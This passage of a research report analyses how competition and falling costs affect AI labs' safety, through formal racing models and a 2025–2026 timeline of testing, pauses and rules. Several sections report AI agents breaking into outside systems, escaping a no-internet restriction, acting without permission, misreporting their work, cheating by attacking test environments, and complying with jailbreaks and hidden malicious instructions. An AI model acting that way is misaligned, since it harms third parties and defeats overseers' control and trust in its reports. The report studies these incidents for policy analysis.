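Cheaper training also lets more developers compete (the access effect). According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more hostility between them can both increase the risk of disaster, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in building the AI.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work.

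They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each expects to gain from AGI, and extra resources may make the result safer. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, and extra resources may instead increase the risk. Cheaper compute could therefore improve safety while there are few labs, but it also attracts new ones and could push their number past the point where it makes AGI more dangerous.

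Jensen and colleagues' equations show how much entry could matter. In the example above with *θ* = 0.5, the chance that at least one of the two labs causes a disaster is 9.8%. Halving the price of compute lowers it to 8.7%, but if the lower price also brings in a third identical lab, it rises to about 13%. Most of the increase comes from having a third lab that could cause a disaster. Entry would do much less harm if only the winner could cause one, so the estimated effect depends heavily on whether the danger comes from every advanced model or only from the first to reach some milestone.

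*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which labs cut responsible development until winning is barely worth it, even counting all the advantages of being first. The argument allows safety work to contribute something to speed, as long as it contributes less than other spending does. If testing prevents failures that would delay a release, for example, a lab in a hurry would still do some of it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that labs can keep racing even after winning has stopped being worthwhile on average. A catastrophe would hurt a lab that had dropped out as much as one that had kept going, so each lab may as well stay in and try to win.

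### Whether shared danger makes labs slow down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) extends this reasoning to a case where the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect a lab's decision to deploy first. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, and there's a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every lab $1,000 billion, whoever deploys first. If all goes well, the first lab to deploy gets $10 billion and the other gets nothing. A lab that deploys first expects to gain $8 billion and lose $200 billion, while a lab that waits expects to lose the same $200 billion and gain nothing. Deploying first is therefore better by $8 billion, and would be even if the catastrophe were ten times as costly.

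Tan argues that once a race is under way, a lab should assume its rival will accelerate regardless of what the lab does. Waiting then doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the lab's decision. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the lab would have a strong reason to do so. Tan contrasts this with an earlier study, which found that labs that have not yet started racing can cooperate if the danger is large enough. He proposes making the lab that causes a disaster liable for it, or requiring the winner to share the prize, because either would make deploying first less attractive.

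Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting each lab react to the other. At every moment, two labs each choose a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. The labs risk a shared disaster only while the more capable lab is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means staying level with safety knowledge.

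A lab's profit grows at rate *m* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *n* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing just as unattractive as the actual risk does. Two thresholds then divide the possible outcomes:

*lower threshold = (1 − g) × (m − n)*

*upper threshold = (1 − g) × m*

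Below the lower threshold, two labs that are level with safety knowledge can't keep pacing, because each would gain by racing. Above the upper threshold, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is. Between the two thresholds, labs may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In one example, *m* = 2, *n* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the labs could end up either pacing together or racing. Two labs that are level each get a value of 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace together and 0.345 if they both race forever. But a lab with a small lead that slows down against a rival that keeps racing regardless gets 0.340. It gives up its lead and ends up racing anyway, so it would rather race from the start. Both labs prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

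A cost shock can make pacing unsustainable if it speeds up capability but not safety research. Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and a breakthrough raises the top speed of capability development from 1 to 1.5 while safety knowledge still advances at 0.5. The gap between the two speeds doubles, so the thresholds double to 1.0 and 2.0, and the labs can no longer sustain pacing. If the breakthrough also speeds up safety research by half, the thresholds rise only to 0.75 and 1.5, and pacing remains possible. Fudenberg and Koh didn't work through this case, but it agrees with their finding that faster safety progress favours pacing.

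In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader close to the safety threshold may slow down and let its rival catch up, after which both pace themselves. If safety is far behind, waiting would mean too much lost growth and exposure to disaster, so the leader keeps racing. A follower that catches up can therefore make restraint easier, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' model it can increase the pressure to cut corners. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's labs can threaten to resume racing if the other does, while Jensen and colleagues' labs choose only once.

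That threat is weaker when a lab can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, some time after building it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short, because a long delay lets a cheating lab build a big lead before anyone responds. *Racing to the precipice* found instead that risk can rise when teams know more about each other. In that model, labs don't watch and respond to each other over time, so information can't help them enforce restraint. Jensen and colleagues cite a later paper that found revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in very intense races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

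### How much faster labs go when they compete

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint profit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

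For this scenario, Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based the numbers on judgment. He also assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, then set the intensity of competition to produce that split. The model therefore produced only the comparison with the common rule, not the 18 months.

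Slowing down has a benefit and a cost in this model. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each dangerous level. Gan calls the net reduction in accumulated risk from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that value is at least

*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

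where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, a month needs to be worth only 0.25%.

Two forces create the difference. The first is the contest. A *κ* of 7.5% means that arriving a year early multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but if every lab arrived a year early, nobody's chances would change. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. With three labs, it counts a third of it. Gan also calculated what would happen without each of them:

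| Situation | Delay accepted if a month is worth | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but a head start doesn't help | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

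Gan doesn't report the 37 months, but it follows from his formula for arrival dates.

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives its gains from speed three times as much relative weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share fell to 44%, so his claim that competition for the prize matters most depends on a pessimistic view of the danger.

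The number of labs has a large effect in Gan's model. Two labs would use 11% of their compute for capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. But Gan assumes that each new lab has as much compute as the existing ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot have far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so adding a developer like them should have a smaller effect than he calculated. He also assumes that adding labs doesn't change the total danger if every lab keeps using the same share of its compute for capability research. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may devote less compute to this research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

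In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving capability. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's research would also improve every other lab's model, so its effect on the shared danger would grow in step with its effect on arrival dates. A lab deciding whether to go faster would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry.

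DeepSeek's publication of R1 was much more limited, because it described finished work and other labs kept their own research private. Gan says real releases fall short of his ideal because of delays, private research, and rivals abroad who can use the published findings. The result has little bearing on open weights as such, because a lab can publish a model's weights without explaining how to build the next one.

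Partial restraint achieves less than a rule that binds every lab. If one lab cut its research share to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop that achieves 27% of the improvement from the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals would slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, speed up or not react to a small act of restraint, depending on the size of the prize. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, leaves the pace unchanged in his model because it sets no limit on speed.

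Cheaper or better safety work also reduces risk less than expected, because labs respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the chance would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the safety gain would be lost.

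### Sensitivity to a faster takeoff

An efficiency breakthrough in AI research could shorten the takeoff period itself. Gan tested this by changing how long takeoff lasts when labs put half their compute into capability research. In these cases, he kept the advantage from a head start the same:

| Takeoff at a 50% research share | Share racing labs choose | Actual length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
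|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% |

Labs choose a faster pace when the technology itself advances faster. Gan assumes the same 75% chance of catastrophe at a 50% research share in each version, so a shorter takeoff concentrates the same risk in fewer months. Each month at a given level of capability is then more dangerous, and labs gain more by moving past that level quickly. Holding the chance at 75% limits what the table can show about a real breakthrough, because a faster takeoff would probably also leave less time for safety research, which might raise the chance at a 50% share above 75%.

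The original calibration fails when takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, because Gan can then find no value for the head-start advantage that would make labs choose a 50% research share. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites have median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are for AI risk in general, not for a race at full speed. A reader who accepts those lower numbers can't use his explanation of why labs race.

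Actual spending is only a loose check on the 50% assumption. Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use was about two thirds in early 2026, but that includes safety research. When Gan assumed a racing share of 75% instead of 50%, the chance of catastrophe rose from 75% to 79%, and the common rule was still far safer. His comparison between racing and coordination therefore depends less on this assumption than on the size of the danger.

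### What the models leave out

Jensen and colleagues assume that labs can't enter or leave the race. This is a serious gap for studying cost shocks, because a sharp fall in costs can bring in new developers while a price war drives others out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that the number of firms can change whether the effect on safety is positive or negative. A full model would have to explain how the price of compute, the number of labs and each lab's safety work change together.

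None of these models includes a lab that is running out of money. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a lab can borrow without limit and buys whatever compute is worth its price. Real labs owe fixed payments for years, and a price cut can push them to move chips from safety research to serving customers, as the section on investment showed. A price war could therefore lower safety at a lab short of cash, even though their model predicts that a smaller prize makes labs more careful.

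These models often make assumptions about safety instead of letting labs choose how much to invest in it. Fudenberg and Koh let safety knowledge advance at a fixed speed, whatever the labs do. Gan fixes the share of compute for safety at 5% and leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals. Both models can show how competition affects the pace of development, but neither can predict whether a lab will cancel a dangerous-capability test after a rival cuts its prices. The models by Jensen and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to addressing that question because they let labs choose how much to spend on safety.

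The most important unknown is *θ*. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence that performance improves with compute in the way they assumed, but much less evidence about safety. They cite research in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. If that means *α* and *β* are about equal, cheaper compute would lower safety whenever *θ* is above 1. But harmlessness in that research meant avoiding rude or harmful answers, which is a poor proxy for avoiding a catastrophe.

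To estimate *θ*, researchers would have to compare AI models of different capability while holding safety work constant, and measure how often each one failed dangerously. Labs usually change capability and safety work together, and the disasters described in the formal models have not happened, so there are no failures to count. *θ* may also differ between dangers. More capable AI models might make fewer accidental mistakes, which would mean a negative *θ*, but be harder to keep from helping with a cyberattack, which would mean a positive one. Cheaper compute could then reduce the risk of accidents while increasing the risk of misuse.

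## What labs did to testing, release decisions and safety rules

A lab that lowers its safety standards after a cost shock could shorten its tests, publish less about them, release a model it would otherwise have held back, or rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the lab's policy for models with capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires adequate safeguards before release for any model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for any model that reaches its Critical threshold, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

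The table lists the main changes at the American labs after R1 and the cost shock nearest to each. The last column is a judgement of how well the evidence connects the two.

| Date | Nearest cost shock | Change in safety practice | Reason the lab gave | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | R1, January 2025 | Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card weeks after releasing the model | The release was experimental | Weak |
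| April 2025 (date of the report) | R1 | OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months | Frequent updates need automated tests | Moderate for competition, weak for R1 |
| 15 April 2025 | R1 | OpenAI allowed itself to ease safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them | Such a release would limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve | Moderate, but indirect |
| February 2026 | Chip rents, rising since October 2025 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of rivals | Pausing depends on having a significant lead | Strong for competition, weak for cost |
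| July–August 2026 | Kimi K3 and OpenAI's price cuts | OpenAI paused some training | A security incident and a more dangerous model | None |
| Late September 2026 | New price cuts on 22 September | OpenAI paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Another incident and failed tests | None |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's own 50% price cut | OpenAI kept its strictest protections on the cheaper model | The model reached the Critical threshold | Points the other way |

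### Fewer days for testing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time and money on reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one of them called this "reckless".

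OpenAI's statements support the longer baseline. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to GPT-4o for several months before its release. But they worked with successive unfinished versions. If testers in 2025 had a few days with a finished model, the two periods aren't quite comparable.

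A claim that labs cut testing time by 40–60% has also circulated, but no primary source supports it. It doesn't match the reported durations either, since going from six months to one week is a cut of about 96%. That percentage means little, because the two durations are for different models and perhaps different groups of testers.

The connection to DeepSeek is uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the cut to competition, particularly from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, but it is a short secondhand account. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI instead. It is also unclear when the cut began. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's safety reviews have become much shorter since GPT-4, which came out almost two years before R1. If OpenAI had made most of the cut by the end of 2024, R1 can't have caused it.

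*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published four days after the newspaper report, gives a different explanation for relying more on automated tests. It says advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This connects testing directly to efficiency, although the efficiency was OpenAI's own. With fixed testing capacity, more frequent releases would mean shorter tests even if OpenAI had no competitors. For example, a team that can do 120 days of testing a year has 60 days for each of two releases but only 10 for each of twelve.

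Under the 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can then request slower "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Models distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, which helps OpenAI release small, cheap models quickly. Good automated tests could find as much as people do in less time, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. The evidence that these shorter tests were worse comes from anonymous testers, who were well placed to know, but outsiders can't question them.

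### The clause on rivals' releases

The same revision of the framework added a clause under which OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause.

OpenAI can ease its safeguards under the clause only if it rigorously confirms that the rival's release has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

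The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good when attackers have an alternative. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If 60% of those 90 can use an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only 36 attacks. Removing them would still allow 36 more attacks, so OpenAI could hardly claim the overall risk had stayed the same. Read strictly, the clause allows OpenAI to ease only safeguards that a rival has made nearly useless.

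The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weaker limit, because almost any safeguard satisfies it if the rival has none. If several labs adopted such a clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them.

Lower training costs make the clause more relevant because they let more developers reach a dangerous capability (the access effect). OpenAI gave the growing number of frontier developers as one reason for revising the framework. But a rival's price doesn't trigger the clause, and OpenAI didn't mention DeepSeek. It also didn't invoke the clause in its detailed accounts of safeguards in August and September 2026, when strong open-weight models were widely available.

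Competitors' releases can also influence OpenAI without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" along with the model's own capabilities. This is part of an ordinary review, so the public might never learn how much weight the group gave to other deployments.

Other parts of the revision had little to do with competition. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger, and introduced reports on how well its safeguards work. Whether the revised framework was looser overall depends on how much each change matters.

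### Late documents and a dropped pledge

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, 13 days after R1, without a system card, the document in which a lab reports its safety tests. Access was at first limited to subscribers paying $200 a month, who could make 100 queries a month. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted that the launch gave the public its first access to the full o3 model. It argued that the launch appeared to violate OpenAI's voluntary commitment to publish safety evaluations with significant new models. OpenAI had published the test results by mid-April, when it listed Deep Research among the models whose findings it had released.

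Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. During those weeks, people could use the model, but outsiders had no safety results to examine. The delay doesn't prove that Google tested the model late, and Google didn't mention costs or DeepSeek in its explanation.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy had more to do with competition. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

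A rule of this kind makes a lab's restraint depend on how close its rivals are. For example, a lab might pause over inadequate safeguards only if it is at least six months ahead. With an eight-month lead, it would pause. If a cheap new method then let a rival cut that lead to four months, the lab would continue with the same safeguards. Cost shocks could therefore affect Anthropic's future decisions, even though none is known to have caused the new rule. The nearest shock in early 2026 was a rise in chip rents, which would, if anything, make it harder for followers to catch up.

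### Training pauses during a price war

OpenAI paused some of its training despite the summer's price war. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored this work under tighter controls.

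OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarted it on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited the abilities of its next model, Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

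OpenAI made these pauses within weeks of Kimi K3's release and its own price cuts, when it had a strong commercial reason not to pause. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, so the episode doesn't show what a lab short of money would have done.

Competition may still have played a part before the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The failure to monitor the model could have been an honest misjudgement, an attempt to save compute, or both, but public evidence supports only the first.

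The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. It adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If that inference used 30% of a lab's compute, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the lab's total, so Constantin overstates the increase by calling it a fifth of the machine.

After its models breached outside organisations during cyber tests, Anthropic also responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some riskier training environments for several weeks.

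On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't identify a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took much longer than the rules allow.

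OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models. By 17 November, it had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The training pause therefore lasted less than two months.

OpenAI's safety framework lagged behind its models. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, but in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version. That version calls for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI instead continued the Astra work that already met its new security requirements and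 paused the rest.

### The model OpenAI shelved and the cheaper ones it released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own defences. OpenAI therefore gave up some useful functions, and probably some sales, during a price war.

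In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Mint reports that, in a different simulation, Britain's AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. OpenAI and AISI tested different behaviour, and a model can improve on one kind while getting worse on another.

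A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes internal tests in which the model continued tasks without permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model could also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

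The decision is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before sales, because an agent that misreports its own work is also a worse product. In the terms of the formal models, the safety tax is low for faults that customers notice, so a lab may fix those even when competition is intense. A model that helped a few criminals but worked perfectly for everyone else would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

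OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November after a fairly short delay, two to seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. Its token prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI may have chosen the date for commercial reasons, but the timing doesn't show that it shortened the tests.

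GPT-6.1 Terra offers a more direct check on whether lower prices lead to weaker safeguards. OpenAI released it in October at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. The model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI says it kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security reports. Terra was about 90% cheaper per token than Astra, and that drop in the price of a model at this level took less than two months. Many more people could then afford to attempt misuse, and the safeguards had to work against all of them. The claim that those safeguards are strong comes from OpenAI itself.

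### Calls for a slower pace and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. Reuters reports that Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Their three companies were competing for the same customers, so each had reason to support a slowdown that also bound the others.

Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab, but wanted any limit on pace to cover the whole industry. He also concludes that its business plan relies on AI speeding up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would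 sacrifice for safety. Companies may understate this willingness in a prospectus, which is meant to attract investors, and exaggerate it in a speech about safety.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to have four layers of checks, which are internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Its text allows that governments might later turn the steps into law.

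With no limit on capability research in Gan's model, raising every lab's share of compute for safety from 5% to 25% reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% for safety and a common limit on capability research, the chance of catastrophe fell to about 4%.

In the first result, the 25% and 75% shares use all of a lab's compute and leave none for serving customers. A real lab could not do this because it needs revenue to cover its expenses, so Gan probably overstates how much labs would speed up.

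OpenAI has changed more of its rules since the accord. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that begin with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully follow the spec. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Models have no live internet access during training, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the restricted environment. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. The requirements began after a security incident and continued while AI shares were falling and token prices were under pressure.

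### How low-cost developers tested their own models

A cost shock can also affect safety without changing any existing lab's rules, if customers move to developers that test less. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, reported scores in maths, coding and general knowledge but no tests for dangerous capabilities. A later version added a safety assessment, in which DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o, and found that a separate filter made the model safer. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions and that better reasoning made those instructions more practical. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without the filter.

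The American testing centre CAISI reported much worse results in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, an updated R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. DeepSeek compared R1 with an older model on its own tests, so the two assessments don't strictly contradict each other. Independent replication would be useful because CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

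Moonshot included some safety testing in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. The tests used automatically generated attacks to compare the model's resistance to harmful requests with that of other Chinese open-weight models. They show how K2 compared with those models but don't measure whether it could give an attacker serious help. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, mainly for capability and political censorship, so its results add little evidence about misuse.

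The developer of an open-weight model also can't rely on monitoring to catch misuse, whereas a closed lab can. The Center for AI Safety describes a Google investigation that found hackers backed by more than 20 governments among the users of Google's Gemini models. Publicly known tricks failed to get past Gemini's safeguards, and Google could close accounts linked to misuse.

Customers moving between developers could greatly reduce how often models refuse malicious requests, even if no model became less safe. The leading American labs' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 64% to 23%. If each of their closed models refused 92% of malicious requests and every other model only 6%, as in CAISI's results, the token-weighted average refusal rate would have fallen from about 61% to 26%. The real change was certainly different, because other developers' models vary.

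Low cost alone doesn't explain limited testing, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are also smaller than OpenAI, publish their models' weights and face different laws. Well-funded developers can test badly too. A cheap model can also inherit good safeguards, as OpenAI claims for Terra.

### What a fair comparison would need

From Kimi K3's release in mid-July 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra's on 17 November, every day fell within about four weeks of a major price cut or the release of a cheaper model. Any change in safety rules during those months, including the pauses that followed security incidents, therefore happened close to a cost shock. Someone who compared only dates could conclude that price competition caused both shorter tests in 2025 and stricter rules in 2026.

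The public record is also uneven. Labs announce new safeguards on the day they adopt them, but shorter testing usually becomes public months later, through leaks that don't reveal when it began. Other causes of changes in safety practices coincide with efficiency breakthroughs and cost shocks. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union.

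A better method would compare a lab that was heavily exposed to the shock with one that was less exposed:

*effect = change in testing at the exposed lab − change in testing at the other lab*

If the first lab cut its testing from 60 days to 20 and the second from 50 to 30, the estimated effect would be a cut of 20 days. The first lab would probably have cut the other 20 days anyway, perhaps because both labs had automated their tests.

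R1 affected every frontier lab, but Google might serve as a less exposed lab for comparison, since its search and advertising business depends less on token prices than OpenAI's revenue does. With only four or five frontier labs, one unusual decision could change the result. The models compared would also have to be similar, because a small update needs less testing than a new frontier model, and a more dangerous model should need more.

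Comparing a lab with its own earlier plans would avoid some of these problems. This is how outsiders know that R1 didn't bring forward o3-mini's release. They can't do the same for testing, because nobody has published a test schedule. A researcher would need the list of tests planned before the shock, the date testers received the final model, the tests they completed and the reasons for dropping any others. The outside auditors under the White House Accord could collect these records, but the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

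## How much money, compute and staff safety work receives

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish their safety budgets in dollars. Anthropic has come closest, by measuring how much of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. For the other four, outsiders rely on pledges, accounts from former staff and counts of published research.

| Lab | What outsiders know |
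|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety's share of AI research compute in one week (6%), and a temporary transfer of about 150 engineers |
| OpenAI | A 2023 promise of 20% of the compute it then had, and the cost of its 2026 monitoring system (roughly 20% extra compute for the inference it covers) |
| Google DeepMind | Its research papers, which outsiders can sort by topic |
| Meta and xAI | No comparable figures |

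### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

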